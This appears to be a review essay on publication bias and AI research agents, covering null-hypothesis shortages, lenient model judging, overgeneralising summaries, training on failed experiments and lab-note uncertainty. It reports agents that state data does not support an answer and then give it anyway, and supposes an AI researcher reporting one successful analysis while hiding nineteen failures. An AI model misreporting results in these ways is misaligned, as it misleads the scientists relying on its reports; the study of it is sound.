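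The comparison probably favors the humans. Their hypotheses come from finished papers, and an author who found no effect may have rewritten the hypothesis to predict none, a practice called HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). The models had to guess without seeing any results. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that authors could draw on preliminary results that no model had. Using preregistered hypotheses would make the comparison fairer.

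The prompt may also have discouraged predictions of null results, because it asked for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible". Avoiding null results would be a sensible response to that instruction for a model that has learned how journals treat them. Running the same test without the word "publishable" would show how much of the gap comes from that word.

Humans rarely propose null results either. Across 1,000 papers, the human authors would propose about 10, and a model would propose between 0 and 3. A model that never predicts a null result might still report one honestly when it gets one, but this study didn't test that.

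### Models as lenient judges

Bao and colleagues also asked each preprint's authors to rate hypotheses that models had derived from it. They received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, who scored the hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Three models then rated the same hypotheses. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, but the models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any of the three qualities.

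Telling the models to give clearly poor ideas a 1 and clearly excellent ones a 9 raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points. The scientists may have been harsher because they knew that AI had written the hypotheses, but that can't explain why the models' own scores were so close together.

The models scored AI-written ideas especially high on novelty. DeepSeek-R1 gave them an average of 7.30, compared with 6.20 for the human authors' hypotheses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67, compared with 4.36. If an AI researcher uses a model like these to choose its next experiment, the model will screen out few ideas.

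Further training can improve this kind of judgement. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. On new pairs in biology, it picked the one the scientist found more novel 69 percent of the time. The best existing models trained to predict human preferences were near chance on the same kind of task. The training data recorded scientists' judgements, which makes it closer to process data than to a finished paper. But the result shows only that the model learned to rank ideas, which it could do while still giving every idea a high score.

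### Training data or preference training?

Bao and colleagues suggest that the shortage of nulls may come from the training data. Scientists seldom publish null results, so the data contains few of them, and a model that compresses its training text may make rare forms of reasoning rarer still. The rival explanation is preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people prefer encouraging answers, this training may make a model less likely to say that an expected effect isn't there.

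If preference training were the whole cause, base models, which have only been pretrained, should propose more nulls than their instruction-tuned versions. The team compared three pairs using the 2026 journal articles. The tuned version of Qwen3-4B proposed 71.1 percent fewer nulls than its base model, and that of Ministral-3B proposed 91.0 percent fewer. The tuned version of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3 percent more.

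Bao and colleagues correctly conclude that there is no consistent pattern, but two of the three differences are very large. A 91 percent drop means that the base Ministral model proposed about 11 nulls for every one from the tuned model. If the tuned model's rate was at least 0.09 percent, as it was for eight of the 18 models listed for these articles, the base model proposed nulls about as often as the human authors did. The OLMo difference may be due to chance. At a rate of 0.3 percent, 10,000 prompts yield about 30 nulls, so a 3 percent increase is about one more null.

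The test therefore counts against the idea that instruction tuning always removes null results. Instruction tuning may still contribute to the bias, and the test provides no evidence that the training data causes it, because it didn't vary the base models' training data. The test also covered only three pairs of small models, and base models follow instructions poorly, so some of their null results may have been rambling that happened to contain "no effect".

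The differences between models also suggest that later training matters. Bao and colleagues note that developers' pretraining data has largely converged, yet Llama 3.1 8B proposed nulls 33 times as often as o1. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, proposed a quarter as many as its chat model, V3. A shared literature might explain why every model proposed nulls less often than humans did, but it would not explain why the models differ so much.

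Bisht and colleagues argue that preference training pulls models towards consensus. They asked 12 models from four developers to propose new hypotheses extending about 100 published papers. Taking ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of ten from one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 for the materials science papers, and from 2.6 to 3.1 for the biology papers. They didn't include base models, so the similarity could have come from pretraining. This similarity also seems to be a separate problem from the lack of nulls, because in the study by Bao and colleagues, the reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as the human authors', but these models were among the least likely to propose a null.

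Whatever the cause, the shortage could make itself worse. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science for null statements of any kind. The share of abstracts without one had been falling, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To test whether AI-assisted editing might have removed such statements, the team had Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 arXiv abstracts from 2019. The rate of null statements didn't change, but this is a weak check for medicine and social science because arXiv mostly covers other fields. The rise could also have causes unrelated to AI, such as larger datasets, which make non-significant results less common.

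### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Models can also distort a result after someone has published it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original abstracts and articles, which came from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding:

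- It drops the numbers or limits, so that a result about certain participants becomes a claim about a whole category.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample becomes what happens in general.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

For example, one trial found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

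Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for summaries, 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 46 of DeepSeek's. LLaMA's count is about four and a half times that of the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee describe its summaries as 39 times more likely to contain a broad conclusion because they compare odds, adjusted for other factors. For 100 medical articles, they also found that the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in those experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

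The study found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the original abstracts, and recommended Claude for this work. This is generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries contained 40 broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5's contained 41, and that one extra conclusion put it below the usual 5 percent significance threshold (p = 0.047) while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed above it (p = 0.064). The evidence for Claude 2 is much better, as its summaries contained 19 broad conclusions.

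An instruction not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models that received it. DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with its count falling from 31 to 24. Most of these models could presumably explain why a summary shouldn't claim more than its source, so this looks like another case where a model can explain a norm but doesn't tend to follow it.

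Peters and Chin-Yee offer the same two explanations that came up for null hypotheses. Scientists often overgeneralise in print, so models may have learned to do the same from papers. People who rate answers during preference training may also favour confident, widely applicable ones. The study can't separate these causes.

Models can also overgeneralise null results. One trial found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats of a certain kind each day. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which turns one trial's null result into a general claim. Overgeneralisation alone therefore doesn't show that a model is biased towards positive results.

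Later studies have tested newer models on related tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about papers on microbes and cancer without inventing or distorting anything. This is encouraging, but with only 75 answers, the true error rate could still be about 4 percent. Models probably also have less room to broaden a finding when they answer a specific question than when they write a summary. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human summaries with those of newer GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models, but it rates overall faithfulness and doesn't measure overgeneralisation separately.

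Publication bias could have a more direct effect when a model summarises many studies together. *Generics in science communication* (2026) points out that experts who combine studies learn to correct for missing null results, and suggests that models may not. Researchers could test this conjecture by giving a model a set of published studies with the null results removed.

### Chauhan's amplification index

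Chauhan tries to estimate the combined effect of these distortions on an AI researcher that finds papers, writes up what they show and judges its own ideas. He starts from the null result gap, which is the difference between how often a field's papers report success and how often its hypotheses hold up. Besides the 0.56 for psychology, Chauhan gives rough values of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

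The gap is a reasonable way to describe a literature, but the drug discovery estimate, like the psychology estimate, doesn't come from a representative sample. It relies on an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark studies, of which 11 were reproduced. Scientists call a study a landmark partly because its result is striking, and luck is more likely to have contributed to striking results than to ordinary ones. Chauhan acknowledges choosing fields with unusually well-documented replication records.

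We also don't know how much of the gap a model absorbs. Chauhan says that an AI researcher "inherits a distorted prior" about how often hypotheses succeed. But models are also trained on reports of failed replications. On EDB-Bio, a test that uses biology hypotheses, models without extra training gave the supported hypotheses too low a probability, which counts against a uniform positive bias.

Chauhan then assigns a multiplier to each stage of the AI researcher's work: 1.4 for retrieval (finding papers), 1.3 for generation (writing) and 1.2 for evaluation (judging). The amplification index is their product:

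A = 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

A few lines later, Chauhan uses the same symbol for the product multiplied by the gap, 0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22. The product alone is supposed to measure how much the AI researcher adds to the distortion, whereas multiplying it by the gap is supposed to give the final size of the distortion. But the original gap is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, and the meaning of 1.22 is unclear. Chauhan describes this value as a "saturated regime" in which little pressure remains to represent falsification.

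Chauhan chose the multipliers with related findings in mind and calls them first-order estimates; nobody measured them in a working system. The retrieval multiplier is based partly on work by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits on null results that researchers never wrote up or published. The null result gap already reflects that loss, so including it in the multiplier risks counting the same bias twice. The generation multiplier relies on Peters and Chin-Yee's range of 26 to 73 percent, which covers only three of their ten models and measures breadth rather than positivity.

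Chauhan shows that smaller multipliers still give an index above 1. With 1.1 at every stage, the index is 1.33. This is inevitable because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, which rules out a stage that corrects the bias. Suppose a retrieval system were designed to find failed replications and had a multiplier of 0.6. The product would be 0.6 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 0.94, and the AI researcher would slightly reduce the distortion.

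The mechanism is still plausible. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. An AI researcher looking for ways to improve self-control would find many supportive early papers. If its search missed the large 2016 replication, which found little support for the effect, it could propose a discredited idea as promising. That null result was published, though, so a better search would find it.

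### Learning when to give up a hypothesis

Bisht and colleagues argue that better search can't recover the ideas researchers tried and abandoned before writing a paper. They say that a collection of successful conclusions "cannot teach how and when to abandon a hypothesis". If they are right, training larger models on more papers won't help, because the additional papers also leave out the abandoned ideas.

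"Cannot" seems too strong, because failed replications, review articles and histories of science all describe ideas that scientists gave up. Bisht and colleagues use one such history themselves, that of Dan Shechtman. In 1982 he saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out, and other scientists were hostile to the finding for years before he won a Nobel Prize for it. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern, but many scientists with plenty of experience of failed experiments rejected it too.

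As evidence, Bisht and colleagues cite simulated discovery tasks by Ding and Li (2025), in which language models could extend known results but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. They also cite *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, a much larger study in which Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, such as identifying unknown ions in a simulated chemistry laboratory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence and changes of belief in a sample of runs, and marked how they were connected.

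In 68 percent of these runs, the agent gathered evidence but didn't use it. It never updated a belief in 71 percent of the runs, and it revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26 percent. On a sample of 25 runs, the automatic labels agreed with human ones 95.7 percent of the time, so labelling errors probably don't explain the pattern.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a human comparison. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so 26 percent is not the share of refuted hypotheses that agents dropped. Agents also failed to use evidence most often in routine tasks (82 percent), where ignoring an intermediate reading may do little harm. But the rate was still 60 percent in tasks that required agents to form and test hypotheses, which is more worrying.

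Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the problem to the "base model", by which they mean the language model inside the agent, as opposed to the surrounding software that supplies its tools and instructions. All three models had been trained further after pretraining, so the finding does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The figure usually quoted in support, 41.4 percent of explained variance for the model against 1.5 percent for the software, concerns success at the tasks rather than willingness to revise beliefs. The study does not compare models trained on different records of research.

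*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took data analysis tasks and either withdrew or reversed the evidence behind the correct answer. When the evidence was withdrawn, Claude agents often reported that the data did not support an answer, then gave the original answer anyway. When it was reversed, agents followed the new data in 61 percent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 percent. The agents may have learned the original answers from published work so firmly that they discounted the data. Repeating the test with unpublished results would help to check this.

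Some of this behaviour changes with the instructions. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. When the software required it to record a belief, link each change to evidence and reach a verdict, it did so. Written updates may not reflect what drives an agent's choices, but these show that the trained agent knew how to revise a belief. It may not have been inclined to do so without being asked.

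## Do models learn more when failed attempts are kept in the training data?

Suppose that ten laboratories try the same protocol. It works in two of them, and only those two publish. A reader who wants to know how often the protocol works can start from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed is

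(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Someone who sees only the two publications calculates 3/4, or 75 percent. Someone who sees all ten attempts calculates 3/12, or 25 percent.

Reading more papers makes the first estimate worse. If 100 labs try the protocol and 20 succeed, the estimated success rate from publications alone is 21/22, about 95 percent, while the estimate from the full record is 21/102, about 21 percent. A careful reader might suspect that some failures are missing and take the papers as evidence only that the protocol can work. But the reader still can't get to the right figure without knowing how many labs tried.

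Adding the missing failed attempts to a model's training data should therefore help. Researchers have tried this with chemical reactions, number puzzles and AI agents, and the results are more mixed than we would expect from the arithmetic.

### Failed reactions in chemistry

Alexander Norquist, a chemist at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, explained in an article by the college that a paper on five new compounds gives the recipes for five reactions, but finding them might have taken 100 reactions. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia, Norquist and colleagues collected nearly 4,000 reactions that Norquist's lab had run over a decade, including many failures recorded only in its notebooks. All were attempts to grow crystals of one family of vanadium compounds. The team described each reaction by nearly 300 properties and trained a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best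 separates successes from failures.

The program then recommended conditions for combinations of ingredients the lab hadn't tried. Its recommendations succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the researchers' own choices, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. The program's success rate didn't depend on how closely the new organic ingredients resembled the old ones, according to ChemistryViews.

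This is good evidence that the notebooks held information that experienced chemists had not extracted. It is weaker evidence about the value of failures, because the 11-point gap is between a program and people who had experienced the same failures. Comparing two programs, one trained with the failures and one without, would be more informative. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, a talk about this kind of archive, reports that leaving out the failed experiments made models overconfident. The chemist Frank Glorius and his group ran a broader comparison on four common organic reactions. They added artificial error to the measurements, shrank the datasets or removed the negative results. According to ChemistryViews, the added error did the least harm, and removing the negative results had a fundamental effect.

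Keeping every failure still doesn't help with experiments that nobody tried, as the Haverford group showed with its own notebooks. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) examined 557 attempts by three students over three years to make vanadium borates. The students had run almost all of them at pH 8, the value in an earlier publication. To test whether this habit made sense, the team ran 548 reactions with 55 different amines, the organic ingredient, under conditions chosen at random within sensible physical limits. Reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH. Popular amines did no better than neglected ones, with 17 of the 27 popular amines giving at least one good crystal, compared with 21 of the other 28.

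Jia and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on 467 of the notebook reactions, failures included, or on 370 of the random ones. They tested them on 110 new reactions with unfamiliar amines. The best notebook classifier was right 69 percent of the time, and the best random-data classifier 79 percent. The notebook classifier did only slightly better than always predicting failure, which would have been right 63 percent of the time because only 41 of the 110 reactions succeeded. The two classifiers disagreed about 23 reactions. The notebook classifier predicted failure for all 23 and was wrong about 16 of them.

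So a notebook full of failures can make a model too pessimistic about conditions that its authors avoided. However, the test favoured the random data, because the test reactions were also random. In a follow-up, each classifier made suggestions that the other didn't for two of the amines, and the notebook classifier did slightly better on these, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12. For six other amines, only the random-data classifier made suggestions that the other didn't, and it found at least one success for each.

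Looking back on this work in *Rolling the dice again*, Joshua Schrier and Norquist admit that chemists also "write down less than we observe". Other archives are biased towards failure from the start. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* draws on 66,000 experiments, mostly on difficult reactions that a chemist had already tried without success. The dataset contains few easy reactions, so its success rate is lower than the typical rate.

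### When failures helped a language model

In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, IBM researchers Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could learn from failed chemical reactions. The model reads and writes molecules as strings of characters, and it had been trained on reactions from US patents to predict a reaction's product. The researchers trained it further in two ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on successful reactions. The second was reinforcement learning, with the reward set by a separate classifier trained to tell successful reactions from unsuccessful ones.

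The team ran both methods with 220 successful reactions of one well-understood type, and again with only 22. The classifier had 748 unsuccessful reactions each time. The table shows how often the model predicted the right product for new successful reactions.

| Successes available | Fine-tuning on successes only | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

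The failures seem to have helped when successes were scarce. With ten times as many successes, the simpler method, which didn't use the failures, did better. The two columns differ in training method as well as data, so the table doesn't show how much the failures themselves contributed. Toniato and colleagues also created these 748 failed reactions by moving one atom in a correct product to the wrong place, and no one had seen them fail in a laboratory.

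They also used a set of real screening experiments, counting a reaction as a failure if it yielded almost no product. Reinforcement learning with failures was ahead on validation data both with a tenth of the successes (64.4 percent against 61.0) and with all of them (89.1 against 87.7). It therefore did better in three of the four comparisons. IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* doesn't mention the one in which it did worse.

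### Learning to search

Records of failed attempts can teach a model facts, such as which of a chemist's reactions failed, and can also show it how to work, because they include what someone did on reaching a dead end. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this idea. It used the number puzzle Countdown, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a short way to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 is 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. A simple search program given the same puzzle worked through about 30 intermediate positions before it found a different solution.

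Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models from scratch on 500,000 puzzles, for the same number of steps. One model learned from the optimal path to each answer, while the other learned from the full traces of 12 simple search strategies, including dead ends. Only 57 percent of the search traces reached the answer, so the second model saw 285,000 correct solutions instead of 500,000. It still scored 51.27 percent on new puzzles, about twice the 25.73 percent scored by the model trained on optimal paths.

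The traces were much tidier than a notebook because they recorded every move back to an earlier position and every check against the target. The second model's answers were also long enough to try many combinations, while the first model had to commit to one.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, corrected for this by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computation. The model trained on direct solutions used its share for parallel sampling, writing many independent answers, and passed if any was right. It now beat the model trained on searches at Countdown but lost to it at Sudoku.

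Part of the explanation is the length of the puzzles. Countdown with four numbers takes three steps, while the hard Sudoku grids had about 60 empty cells. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time would complete three steps without a mistake in 86 percent of attempts, but 60 steps in only 5 percent. Starting again therefore works well for Countdown, but for hard Sudoku it is better to be able to go back and repair a mistake.

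The quality of the searches mattered too. The program that wrote the Countdown traces solved 57 percent of the puzzles, and larger models trained on those traces did no better than small ones. The models had learned the program's inefficient habits along with its ability to recover. The Sudoku program solved about 98 percent of its puzzles, so models could learn much more from its traces. Spelling out every step also hurt performance. When Qin and colleagues cut one intermediate step from the Countdown traces, the model trained on them roughly caught up with the direct model.

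After reinforcement learning, the Countdown model trained on searches solved nearly 70 percent of new puzzles, more than the program it had learned from. The direct model became better at its first attempt, but its answers became less varied, so extra attempts helped it less. Combining the two kinds of data can also help. In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) inserted steps from the optimal solution into failed searches and trained a search model on the result. The model's accuracy rose by 13 percent, and by 20 percent with reinforcement learning.

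Countdown solutions are easy to check with certainty, unlike most research results. Parallel sampling is harmless when anyone can confirm that 98 − 80 = 18. But an AI researcher that ran 20 analyses of noisy data and reported the one that "worked" without mentioning the other 19 would be p-hacking.

### Agents trained on failed runs

A trajectory is the full record of what an AI agent did on a task and what happened. *FailForge* (2026) notes that most developers keep only the trajectories that pass a check. They do this because fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate whatever is in its training data. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) makes the strict claim that a trajectory is worth no more as training data than its weakest step, even if it ends in a working program.

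Raw failures have nonetheless helped in some cases. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on worked reasoning that included chains ending in a wrong answer. These models did better on unfamiliar kinds of problems than models trained only on correct chains. The team attributes this to the sound steps that chains with wrong answers often contain, and to the extra variety, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. If so, the benefit came largely from the correct steps in the failed attempts.

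One compromise is to keep the failures but label them, though results so far have been disappointing. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024), where people taught robots by chat, training on successes and failures together gave worse results than training on successes alone. Telling the model which outcome to aim for made little difference. *LEAF* (2026) describes a similar test with two newer robot models. During training, each task's instruction also stated whether the attempt had succeeded or failed, and at test time it asked for success. The models learned little from the failures. However, the test held the total amount of training fixed, so each failed attempt replaced a successful one. A developer with spare computing power could add the failures without training less on the successes.

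Correcting failures is now more common than labelling them. For *Motif 3* (2026), the developers used a preliminary model to find decisions that tended to cause trouble in unsuccessful runs, then generated similar situations with better actions. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), a stronger model corrects an agent's faulty steps as the agent works, but only runs that end in success go into the training set. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, instead picked useful actions out of failed runs by stronger models. Their agents then solved some subtasks they had previously failed.

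*SWE-Lego* (2026) describes a neater method for programming agents, called masking. Ordinary training minimises the average of −log *p* over the words of the example. Masking gives each word a weight *m*, which is 0 in a faulty step and 1 elsewhere in the agent's output:

loss = −Σ *m* log *p* / Σ *m*

The model still sees the faulty step in the text before the correction, but training doesn't reward it for writing such steps. This raised performance by over two points. A program finds faulty steps by searching for error messages. It deliberately skips errors that appear when an agent reproduces a bug or runs a test, because those errors are the information the agent needed.

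The same distinction would matter for notebooks, where a failed run may be a mistake, such as a mistyped command, or a finding, such as a null result from a sound experiment. If a developer masked every failed run, the model would learn what scientists do after a failure but get no practice in recording the failure.

A run that fails at one goal often shows how to reach another. For example, if an agent was supposed to find one item but found a different one, the run shows how to find the second. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the goal to match what the agent did, which turns the failed run into a successful example. Across four models, this improved results by 7.6 to 11.4 percent over training on successes alone. Relabelling 3,000 runs cost $2.98.

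Relabelling is sensible for web browsing, but in research it would be HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known), and the record would no longer show the original hypothesis. *AgentHER* doesn't test whether training on relabelled runs makes a model more inclined to HARK in its own work. That would be worth testing before anyone applies the method to experiments.

Agents may also perform better when failed actions are removed from the text they read before their next move. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Failure*. They paused a small model partway through household tasks in a simulated home and inserted up to three invalid actions with their error messages, without changing anything in the home. The insertions lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than neutral text of the same length did, and removing existing failures helped.

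This experiment was about an agent's working context, not its training data, and the failures were again botched commands, not null results. Still, it suggests that an AI researcher might work better with its failures removed from its context, but would then have no record of them when it writes the paper. A separate log that the agent can't edit would avoid this problem if someone made the agent consult it.

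Failure data can improve prediction and search, but none of these studies measured whether it makes a model report failures honestly. They measured only whether an agent gets more answers right. Suppose two AI researchers each try 20 versions of a method and one version works. If one researcher reports all 20 attempts and the other reports only the version that worked, they would get the same score on every test described here.

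### Lee's case for publishing failures

Lee wants journals and other outlets to publish failures so that models can use them. Lee argues that leaving failures unpublished used to be reasonable, because finding another lab's failed attempt took more effort than repeating it. A language model can search such records easily. Developers are also running short of new human writing to train on, and unpublished failures may be the largest unused supply. Lee suspects that they would also help models review papers, which models already do. A detection company flagged 21 percent of 75,800 reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference as entirely AI-generated.

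Lee is too optimistic in concluding that the methods for learning from failure already exist and only the data is missing. Lee cites Toniato and colleagues for an improvement in accuracy but doesn't mention the comparison in which fine-tuning on successes did better, and the robot experiments suggest that developers still don't reliably know how to use a labelled failure. Lee's stronger example is *BaNEL* (2025), by Sangyun Lee, Amos and Fanti, in which a generative model improved greatly on some tasks with rare rewards after learning from failed attempts alone.

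Lee doesn't propose publishing every failure, because he or she fears that many careless reports would be worse than the current lack of reports. The essay distinguishes failures caused by a flawed method, sound experiments that found nothing, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two happened. Lee thinks a sound null result is almost always worth publishing, but a failure caused by a flawed method is worth publishing only if others are likely to repeat the mistake.

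This rule would still filter the evidence, though less severely. Suppose three of the eight failures in the ten-lab example came from unusual blunders and stayed unpublished. A reader would then see two successes in seven attempts and estimate 3/9, or 33 percent. That may be a fair estimate for a careful lab, but it is too high for labs in general.

Publishing failures could also affect honesty more directly. Lee thinks scientists would have less reason to disguise failures if they got credit for them, but concedes that this depends on hiring and promotion committees. A plainly written null result, unlike a masked or relabelled run, would also give a model an example of the conduct developers presumably want it to copy. It is uncertain whether a model would copy it, and Lee admits that the essay includes no new experiment.

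Lee proposes two experiments. In the first, models would estimate the chance of success of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from the information available at the start, to show whether they are too optimistic. In the second, models would make the same estimates with different background material: none, related successes, related failures, both, or both with the causes of failure classified. Lee expects successes alone to make the estimates worse than no material would, and the last option to make them best. But the records would go into the prompt, so the second experiment would test how well a model uses failures it is given, not what it would learn by training on them.

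## Do models keep the doubts that researchers write down?

A notebook page often mixes what a scientist is sure of with what they only suspect. The scientist might write that a reading dropped sharply after five minutes, that the second reading may not be reliable, and that a fresh buffer would be worth trying next time. A finished paper would probably include only the first remark. A model trained on the notebook gets all three, but it may not distinguish the observation from the doubt or the suggestion.

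The closest study of this problem is *Notes2Skills*, which turned lab notes into written instructions for an AI agent. The agent read these instructions but was not trained on the notebooks, so its weights (the adjustable numbers that training changes) stayed the same. The study therefore tests whether a scientist's doubts reach the agent intact, but not whether training can teach a model the habit of doubting.

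### Fact, judgment and suggestion

The team gave one of three labels to each statement that should affect later analysis.

| Label | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "This part is invalid, truncate it" | Cut or discard data, if the recording supports it |
| Judgment | "I am not sure the second read is reliable" | Keep the data and flag it for a person |
| Suggestion | "Try a fresh buffer next time" | Treat it as advice |

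The label "fact" means only that the author sounded sure, even if that certainty was misplaced. Millikan's "Error high will not use" would count as a fact, although his reason for leaving out the oil drop was questionable.

An agent can make two opposite errors with notes like these. In uncertainty laundering, it turns a tentative note into a firm decision, for example by deleting the second reading because the scientist doubted it. In directive loss, it treats a firm instruction as an opinion and keeps data the scientist had ruled out. An agent that flags everything for review avoids the first error but makes the second every time.

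*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the first error in AI systems that work in several steps. The system makes an uncertain choice at one step, passes on the result with no sign of the uncertainty, and treats it as settled at the next step. The paper proposes attaching a signal from the model's internal state to each handover. Summaries lose a qualification in much the same way when they turn one trial's result into a general claim.

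*Notes2Skills* annotated 461 short passages to test whether models could find and label these statements. Of the passages, 201 came from two senior researchers' informal notebooks in mixed Chinese and English, 155 from notebook entries published online, and 105 from formal protocols. Three models then labelled 87 test passages.

The detection score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real instructions that a model finds with the share of its detections that are right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.682 with only a description of the task and 0.737 with a few worked examples, the best result of any model. Even with the examples, it got the whole answer right (whether there was an instruction, its type and its certainty) for only 52 percent of passages. Most errors about certainty involved confusing facts with judgments, a distinction that determines whether an agent may discard data.

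### Three sessions in the laboratory

A program that didn't use a language model then copied 149 labelled instructions into files, along with the scientists' original words. It kept every instruction and label.

In a harder test, the team checked whether an agent would act on the labels. They used 48 recordings from three sessions with a nanopore, a tiny hole used to detect single molecules by their effect on an electric current. For each recording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could keep it, flag it for review, raise the threshold for detecting a molecule, cut it off at a certain time, or discard it. Experts had already decided the right action for each recording from the notes and the signals. The table shows how many recordings the agent handled correctly, and how many it would have got right by flagging everything.

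| What the agent used | Session 1 (17 files) | Session 2 (22 files) | Session 3 (9 files) | Total (48 files) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook as written | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Labelled instructions | 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| Labelled instructions, a cautious policy and a checking program | 15 | 22 | 7 | 44 |
| The same, with labels from a model | 14 | 15 | 2 | 31 |
| *Flagging every file* | *14* | *20* | *4* | *38* |

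In the first two sessions, 34 files needed review. The agent that read the notebook as written flagged none of them, despite instructions in its prompt to treat tentative interpretations conservatively. Showing the agent the labels helped only a little, and in the first session it still flagged none of the 14 doubtful files.

The large improvement came when the team added a cautious policy to the prompt and let a program overrule the agent. The program blocked drastic actions unless both the notes and the signal supported them. It could also replace an overcautious choice with a cut proposed in the notes, if the signal matched. So the scientist's doubts were preserved mainly because a program outside the model enforced them.

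The full system gave 44 correct answers, only 6 more than flagging every file would have given. But it correctly handled 8 of the 10 files that needed some other action, all of which would have been wrong if every file were flagged.

The total of 44 also depended on labels that people had checked. With labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell to 31, fewer than flagging everything would have achieved. The model detected instructions that the scientist had not given, and in the second session only 35 percent of its detections were real. The test is also small, with one kind of instrument and one agent, and *Notes2Skills* recommends testing the checking rules on new sessions.

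### Training models not to doubt

If an agent tends to ignore doubts in its instructions, developers might hope to train the model to doubt. The best evidence that training can change a model's habit of doubting comes from an experiment that removed it. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) told five models to solve mathematics problems without expressing uncertainty or doubt, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct solutions.

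They then tested the models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US school mathematics competition.

| Model | Before | After | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 11 |

Every model got worse, even though every solution in the training data was correct. With only 30 problems, a loss of two correct answers could easily be luck, but a fall from 24 to 13 is much harder to explain that way. The two DeepSeek models, which had learned to write long reasoning traces full of second thoughts, lost the most.

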